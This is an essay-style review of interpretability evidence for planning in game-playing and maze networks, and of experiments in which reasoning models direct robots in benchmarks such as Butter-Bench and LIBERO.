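They also compare their result with a similar account of a network trained on the board game Othello. This network received only lists of moves from random games and learned to predict which moves would be legal next. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers edit the activations so that the probes read a different board, the network predicts moves that would be legal on that board. So the network tracks the pieces and uses this information to predict moves, but it seems to do this with many local rules. For example, when someone plays at the end of a row and the next two squares are occupied, one rule marks three neighbouring squares as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct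 it. The network's top prediction is an illegal move about one time in 10,000, whereas a short program would never make this mistake. Since the games were random, planning ahead would not have improved the network's predictions, so its rules don't show what a network learns when planning helps.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied the outputs of language models rather than their internal workings. They tested how well three simple statistics predict the probability a model gives to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Together these explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in those probabilities. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

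The figure is weaker evidence for a bundle of rules than it sounds. Common words and phrases are more likely to come next, so any good predictor of text would have to follow these statistics closely, however it worked. In a detective story, naming the murderer may take reasoning, but most words are easy to guess from their neighbours, and one name hardly affects the variance over a whole book.

### Looking ahead in chess

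Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network picks a move after processing the board once, yet it has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

In one of their puzzles, White must sacrifice a knight on the square g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether those for h4 affect the choice of the knight move. They changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on it, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original position.

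Across 22,500 puzzles, they did this for the square where the player's move after the immediate one would land. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log-odds of the correct immediate move, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They left the changed square and the square of the immediate move out of the comparison because both matter for obvious reasons. The most influential of the remaining squares reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

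They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting it to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

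This is good evidence that the network chooses some moves by considering what comes after them. Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that the network solves, so looking ahead may matter less in ordinary positions. They also didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several sequences, up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position.

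### A planner made of local rules

Sokoban does not meet Kirsh's conditions for reactive control because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a Sokoban-playing network with only 1.29 million parameters. It learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no world model or search program.

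A probe of the network could predict the boxes' movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The network's plan improved when it had more time. Showing it the starting position for six extra steps before it could act raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network often walked in circles early in a level, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times.

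Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to change the plan in a similar network. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added a probe's weights for "never goes here" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the probe's weights for the appropriate direction to the activations where the long route began. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size instead. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved using the long route.

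| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random numbers | Box's route | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the control, random numbers also sent the player the long way in about 30 per cent of levels, so a success rate of 50 or 60 per cent would have been unimpressive without that comparison. Most of the real success rates are far above 30 per cent.

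Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network contains grids of activations, with one number for each square of the board. A high number in one grid means that a box on that square will go right, a high number in another means that it will go down, and so on. The weights between the grids act as local rules. If a box will move right from one square, one rule raises the activation for moving right from the next square. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths conflict, the one with higher activations suppresses the other.

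To check this account, the researchers erased what the network had stored in these grids from earlier steps. The success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other grids. The network had trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, so it could not have solved a 40 by 40 level from memory, but it solved one when the researchers made its rules for extending paths 1.4 times stronger.

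Each rule is about as simple as a reflex in Brooks's walking robot. Together they extend possible routes, drop the ones that hit a wall and settle on one, similar to the way the signals in Toto's landmarks found the shortest way through an office. The planner is made of these rules, so deleting them would remove it too. A network can therefore have the general method described earlier and still consist entirely of narrow rules, in which case it is both following rules and planning.

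It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024 the Sokoban researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later study did find competing paths, but nothing in them records their length. A short path usually wins because it reaches the box sooner.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

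*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, identifies candidate rhymes before it begins the line that needs one. The model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, so it could in principle choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. In one couplet the first line ended in "grab it", and activity that represents "rabbit" appeared before the second line had started. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

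The inserted word changed the rest of the line as well as its ending, so the model was choosing words that led up to one it had not yet produced. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude study as qualitative and proposes much simpler tests for this kind of planning, which it applies to rhyming and question answering.

There is also some evidence that language models reuse internal machinery. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, where a feature is a pattern of activity that represents something, such as largeness. This supports a core in the sense of a shared process, at least for concepts, but it does not show that a model uses one planner for both verse and housework. Even within arithmetic, reuse is only partial. In Llama 3, roughly 45 per cent of the neurons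 that matter for each of the four operations matter only for that operation.

### Subtracting the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the removal claim on a learned agent. The network had learned to reach a piece of cheese in thousands of different mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a small area at the top right, but the researchers then placed it anywhere in the maze.

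In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. In many of the remaining cases, it went towards the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there. This suggests that the cheese's visual closeness triggered the behaviour.

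Eleven of the 128 grids of activations in one layer track where the cheese is. Setting a single activation to a high value, out of 32,768 in that layer, often made the network walk to the corresponding place and ignore the real cheese. To remove the response to cheese, the researchers recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with cheese and without it, and subtracted the difference from then on:

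*A*′ = *A* − (*A*_cheese − *A*_none).

Across 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese where the routes diverged. It often headed for the top right as if the cheese weren't there.

This follows from the formula. At the start of the maze, *A* is the same as *A*_cheese, so *A*′ equals *A*_none, and the later layers receive exactly the same input as in a maze without cheese. Elsewhere the match is only approximate, but Mini and colleagues found that the subtraction often has the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. The walk to the corner is therefore the network's behaviour when it detects no cheese.

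That is another tendency, not a deeper goal. Training rewarded the network only for reaching cheese, and the corner mattered only because the cheese was there. The network had also shown this tendency before the experiment, in the mazes where it passed up the cheese. When the stronger response disappeared, the weaker one took over, much as Smith's rats returned to an old habit when the researchers switched off the newer one.

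If the network had been pursuing the reward, with the cheese as the usual way to get it, it would have behaved differently. With no sign of cheese, it might reasonably have tried the corner first. But after finding nothing there, it should have searched the rest of the maze, and in later mazes it should have stopped trying the corner. The network could hardly have done this, because it chooses each step from the current image alone and has no memory of where it has been.

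The experiment is also a flawed test of the removal claim. If the aim was to reach the cheese, then going to the corner was the bias, and the researchers removed the response that served the aim. A fairer test would remove the attraction to the corner and check whether the network then always goes to the cheese. Mini and colleagues did construct a set of numbers for the corner. Adding it made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to, so they haven't shown what the network would do without that attraction.

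### Checkmates that disappear in the last layer

The Leela network provides a better case for the removal claim. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read which move the network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some intermediate layer but finally chose another. They call these forgotten puzzles, and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

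The look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles. The square of the player's later move was again unusually important, and a probe could decode that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. The network's separate output for estimating who will win rated the correct move higher than the chosen one in 97 per cent of cases. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quieter move.

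Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used ordinary positions to estimate which change in the activations makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and random changes helped much less.

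This is close to what the removal claim predicts. After the researchers weakened a bias, without retraining the network, it chose in most cases based on where the moves would lead. They also checked that the preference was a mistake in these positions. The network is trained to imitate the results of a search. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move.

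Some of the improvement may have come from making the network's play bolder in general, which would help on puzzles because they often reward a sacrifice. With the same change, the network solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than preserve solutions that earlier layers had already found. It also made the network fail some puzzles that it had previously solved.

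In ordinary play the last layer is very useful. Without it, the network's rating in a tournament between the layers fell from 2,268 to 1,670. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a player with that deficit scores about 3 per cent:

1 / (1 + 10^(598/400)) ≈ 0.03.

Leela thus has look-ahead and learned preferences in one network, and either can determine the move. The preferences usually help, and removing them all would leave a much weaker player. But in some positions they override a correct calculation, and weakening one of them there can reveal a solution the network had already found.

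### Whether a word predictor can reason

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that we shouldn't describe what language models do as reasoning. A language model turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next word. Because its vocabulary and the amount of text it can take in are both finite, it is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit a body of text but doesn't enforce logic. Højer attributes any consistency in a model's conclusions to regularities in that text. He also cites a study in which nonsensical chains of thought still improved performance on some tasks.

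He proposes measuring the model's consistency. If two prompts are logically equivalent, the probabilities the model gives to what comes next should differ by at most a small amount ε. If a conclusion follows from a prompt by a rule of logic, the model should give it a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, if a model has read that all the cups are dirty and that this is a cup, and it gives "dirty" a probability of 0.97, then δ is 0.03 for that inference.

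Højer is right that nothing in the training guarantees logical consistency, and the arithmetic study shows a model getting sums right without a reliable method. But describing a model as a Markov chain leaves open how it arrives at its probabilities. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside the Leela network, which also turns a position into a probability for each move. A program that subtracts by the school method and prints the answer fits the description too. Saying that a robot has a policy, which is true of every robot, similarly leaves open how it chooses its actions.

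The failures that Højer cites come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and current models are far more capable, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Regularities in text seem unlikely to produce those results unless they include general ways of working things out. If they do, the disagreement is mostly about what "reasoning" means. But a high score doesn't show how a model achieved it, and the models whose insides researchers have examined in this detail are much smaller and older than those that score highly.

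### Interfering with a robot's network

A vision-language-action model is also far larger than the game-playing networks. π0.7 has almost 4,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, but the methods used to study the smaller networks still apply to it.

An engineer could disable the habit of reaching for the salad dressing's usual place by recording the activations that distinguish the familiar layout from others and subtracting them while the robot works. If the robot then reaches for the bottle itself, the habit was hiding a skill the robot already had, as the preference for safety did in Leela. If it reaches for another place from its training, the result is like the maze network's walk to the corner.

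Finding a skill underlying the habit would still not show that the robot chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. To test this, the engineer could look for activity that represents the sweet potato coming out hot, before the robot has loaded the air fryer. The engineer would then change that activity to represent the potato coming out cold, without telling the robot that anything is wrong with the fryer. The robot should use the oven instead if it chooses by predicted outcomes, but load the fryer as usual if it has only learned the order of the steps.

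## Robots directed by general-purpose reasoning models

Editing a prediction inside π0.7 would take a lot of work, but many robots now decide what to do with a separate model that an engineer can remove. This is usually a general-purpose reasoning model, a language model that also takes in images and writes out a chain of thought before it answers. If robots need a core of intelligence, such a model is the obvious candidate, so comparing robots with and without one directly tests whether they need that core.

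In the more common design, the reasoning model breaks a request into steps and passes them to a motor policy, typically a VLA, which alone controls the motors. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe Google's planning model as a "high-level brain" that leaves the movements to other software. In an example from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted the fruit and vegetables on a blue plate and the contents of a mug in a bowl. Given this request, a photograph of the table and a list of seven skills, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced eight commands, from picking up the banana to pouring from the mug into the bowl. The design resembles the three-layer robots of the 1990s, with a language model in place of the hand-written planner.

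Alternatively, the reasoning model can specify the movements itself. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does this in rounds. In each round, it receives the camera images and the gripper's position, reasons, and outputs how far to move and turn the gripper. Ordinary control software then works out the joint angles and moves the arm. Anthropic reports that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

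### Fetching butter in 2025

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs, 2025) tested the planner alone by using a robot too simple to need a learned motor policy, a wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner. Ready-made software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance. The model could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, read the map and exchange messages with people. It had to find a delivery, work out which bag contained butter, take the butter to someone and wait until they had picked it up. Each model tried each of six tasks five times.

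The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the runs. Three people who steered the same robot from a web page and did not know the building averaged 95 per cent. In one task the user had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. The people always did this, but no model did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. When the robot could travel only four metres at a time, the models repeatedly picked points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls.

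The robot had no motor policy, so a clumsy one can't explain these results. The planners of 2025 were often bad at planning, and choosing points on a straight line looks more like a crude heuristic than a search over routes. Sharrock and colleagues also note that the robotics company Figure used a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters, to direct its humanoids. They infer that better movement would have improved demonstrations such as folding clothes more than better reasoning would.

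### A reasoning model that learned to move an arm

A year later, Tang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, entirely in simulation and without demonstrations. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 otherwise. The model made eight attempts from each starting position, and training gave attempt *i* the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average *R*) / (standard deviation of *R* + ε),

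where *R* is the reward and ε is a tiny constant. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success therefore gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning. Unlike imitation learning, this method rewards only the result.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the model's success rate rose from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. Its builders could also shorten its reasoning without changing the network. It wrote about 860 tokens (words or parts of words) before each move at the low setting and 3,230 at the highest.

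| Group of LIBERO tasks | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 30.4 | 85.8 |
| Object | 35.9 | 97.0 |
| Goal | 18.9 | 61.4 |
| Long | 2.5 | 53.2 |
| Average | 21.9 | 74.4 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the model's ability on these tasks comes from reasoning at length before each move. They trained it only at the highest effort setting, so part of the drop may have occurred because it wasn't trained to reason briefly. But GPT-6 Astra, which they did not train, also improved from 49.3 per cent at medium effort to 80.6 per cent at maximum effort.

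It is less clear what the reasoning is for. The model has no separate software for finding objects, so it may spend much of its text estimating where the cup is instead of comparing possible actions. Small errors add up over a long task and could explain much of the gap on long tasks, though probably not all of it, so the gap is weaker evidence of a special need for planning than it seems. At low effort, the average success rate for the three shorter groups is 28 per cent, so two such tasks in a row would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. At the highest effort, the same calculation gives 66 per cent.

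The advantage of reasoning is clearer when the task changes. The next table compares the model with π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

| Change | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

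π0.5 is better whenever the movement it learned is still the right one, and much worse when it has to move differently. The 0.75 per cent is probably too low because of LIBERO-PRO's problem with outdated instructions, but even the 26 per cent that π0.5 achieved with the correct ones in an independent test is less than half the reasoning model's score. The reasoning model has weaknesses of its own. Its success rate fell by 36.5 percentage points when the arm started in an unusual position.

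After further practice on two tasks in another simulator, the model controlled a real two-armed robot it had never encountered. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, which involved picking up various objects or pushing three blocks into line with a set square. The original model succeeded in none, and the version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7. With only 30 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent. The model also chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol to test whether a solution was alkaline, a task with no counterpart in its robot training. For tasks like this, it needed a detailed written description of the robot and the job.

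A move takes about 4.3 seconds of reasoning even on very fast hardware, and occasionally more than half a minute. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* lists this delay as a current limitation of the approach, along with lower reliability than established robotic systems.

### A simulated humanoid and a car factory

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and program code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

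GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

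The saved files make it harder to tell what the reasoning contributes. A model may have worked out how to press a piano key during practice, written a program for it, and then run that program in the test. In that case, the model used reasoning to produce a rule, but only had to follow the rule to play the melody. Researchers could check this by running the saved programs in the new scenes without the model.

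华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar result from another comparison. Four leading reasoning models beat a dedicated robot policy at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly with both hands once the instruction mentioned the handles.

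Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks them first and second in an index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system designed only for robot control. The language models are still slow, and the most capable are the most expensive.

Google DeepMind keeps the planner and the motor policy separate. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's most capable vision-language-action model so far. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid running the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A planning model kept track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

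This is good evidence that the combination can do useful factory work, although the company did not disclose the number of trials. It does little to show whether the job needed a reasoner, because an ordinary program can keep track of a fixed sequence of parts, and the report gives no result for the motor policy without the planner.

### A planner that can't correct the movement

Tsagkas and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge, such as what a banana is, from procedural knowledge, such as how to turn something by 90 degrees. They trained three robot policies on 16 demonstrations of turning a carrot and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, then instructed them to turn the banana. Two of the policies, π0.5 and OTTER, usually reached for the banana and moved it back. They identified the right object but performed the action paired with it in training.

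The researchers' own policy, w²VLA, receives the object's location and the name of the skill through separate channels. Across four pairs of tasks like this one, it scored 91.7 per cent on the new combinations, compared with 38.2 for π0.5 and 30.6 for OTTER. All three scored above 93 per cent on the combinations they were trained on. The score gives equal credit for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task.

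They also tested w²VLA, which succeeded in 88.6 per cent of the original LIBERO tasks and in the same share when the instructions were reworded. The planner turns each version of an instruction into the same command, so the motor policy never receives the new wording. When the camera moved, success fell to 9.8 per cent. The policy had learned which movement goes with each position in the image, and those pairings are correct only from the original viewpoint. Losing sight of the objects can't explain the failure, because the simulator supplied their outlines.

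Suppose the planner detected that the gripper kept closing 10 centimetres to the left of the cup. It could not make the policy aim further right, because it can send only the name of a skill and the name of an object. Its position is partly like that of Alexander's side module, which understood that the robot was burning the wrong things but had no influence on the laser. The planner, however, can choose another skill or order another attempt. If each attempt had an independent 9.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.902¹⁰, or 64 per cent. But a shifted camera causes much the same error each time, so repetition should help far less. Tsagkas and colleagues did not test whether the planner would detect the error.

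This failure is specific to one motor policy and is not shared by every robot with a planner. In the same comparison, π0.5 still succeeded 72 per cent of the time after the camera moved. A reasoning model with more direct control of the robot can also lack the precision to act on what it has recognised. In Butter-Bench, one model set out to warn people about some stairs, but drove the robot over the edge after moving closer to photograph the stairs.

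The reasoning model also has to receive information about what the robot has done. In the RoboColiseum tests that 华尔街见闻 describes, researchers stopped telling the system how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. When they removed the record of earlier steps, the robot put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement, much as the wasp in Wooldridge's story kept inspecting her burrow.

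### Doing without a reasoner

Many of the skills in these tests don't need a reasoner. Genghis walked with 57 small state machines, and a table of recorded movements could grasp a cup. Demonstrations can teach much more delicate skills. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenges says he had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots learned both from demonstrations, using only vision. This supports the sufficiency claim for individual skills if a trained network counts as a manageable set of rules, and whether it does depends on what the network contains.

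The reasoning model might itself be a collection of heuristics, and nobody has examined the models that score highest on robot tests closely enough to tell. It could consist of narrow rules and still plan, as the Sokoban network does. But if it has only learned which steps usually follow which requests, the robot just has a larger collection of heuristics, some of them expressed in words.

Experimenters could test whether the written reasoning guides the robot's actions by editing it, as they could with the rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down while playing ARC-AGI-3. For example, they could change a predicted result so that pulling a drawer appears to jam it, leave the images unchanged, and see whether the model pushes instead. Comparing low and high reasoning effort can't answer this question, because it shows only that more text helps.

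### Taking the reasoner out

Three studies from 2026 compare a motor policy alone with a system that adds a reasoner to it. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* tested nine reasoners with the same version of the motor policy π0.5. *VoLo* also tested its reasoner without the learned motor policy. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements that π0.5 proposed.

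| Study | Tests | π0.5 alone | With a reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Addressing the Orchestration Gap* | LIBERO-PRO | 12.8 | 44.3 to 53.3 |
| *VoLo* | RoboVoLo | 12.6 | 41.8 |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | 42 RoboDojo tasks | 11.4 | 31.2 |

In *VoLo*, the reasoner and the learned motor policy did much better together than either did alone. Without the policy, the reasoner succeeded only 17.8 per cent of the time. On the RoboDojo tasks, adding the reasoner raised the average score from 5.8 to 35.0 for tasks that require memory, but only from 12.4 to 18.5 for precise work.

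The baseline on LIBERO-PRO again includes scores of 0 or 1 per cent for changed tasks. If the independent figure of 26 per cent applies to those tasks, π0.5 alone would average about 25 per cent overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would still nearly double that, to 49 per cent. The reasoner worked around π0.5's habits without removing them, so this isn't evidence for the removal claim.

These comparisons also change more than the reasoner, because the combined systems can look again after a failure and issue a new command. A simple program that did the same might achieve some of the improvement. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* attributes the gain to this closed loop rather than to any particular model, because the gain appeared with all nine reasoners. But more capable reasoners did better, especially on tasks that needed a new sequence of steps.

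*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because it compares planners with and without a thinking step before they answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking raised success from 58.5 to 75.2 per cent on tasks designed to require reasoning, from 48.7 to 58.2 on long tasks and from 70.5 to 74.4 on short ones. With the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking added less than one percentage point on the reasoning tasks. The choice of motor policy could matter far more, with success on long tasks ranging from 7.5 to 52.4 per cent across policies.

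*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that improving the motor policy makes execution more robust but isn't enough for long, complex tasks. Replacing the planner while keeping the same motor policy helped most with planning. But both planners were language models, so this comparison shows the value of a better reasoner and not the value of having one at all.

A fair test would compare the reasoner with a fixed script that sends the usual commands and repeats any step that fails. Both would use the same motor policy, cameras, object-finding software, number of attempts and time limit. In an ordinary kitchen the script might do just as well, so the engineer would then give both the test with the broken air fryer. If only the reasoner switches to the oven, it is contributing something the loop and the motor skills don't. Someone could then add a rule about the oven to the script, so the engineer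 should have other faults ready that the script's author hasn't seen.
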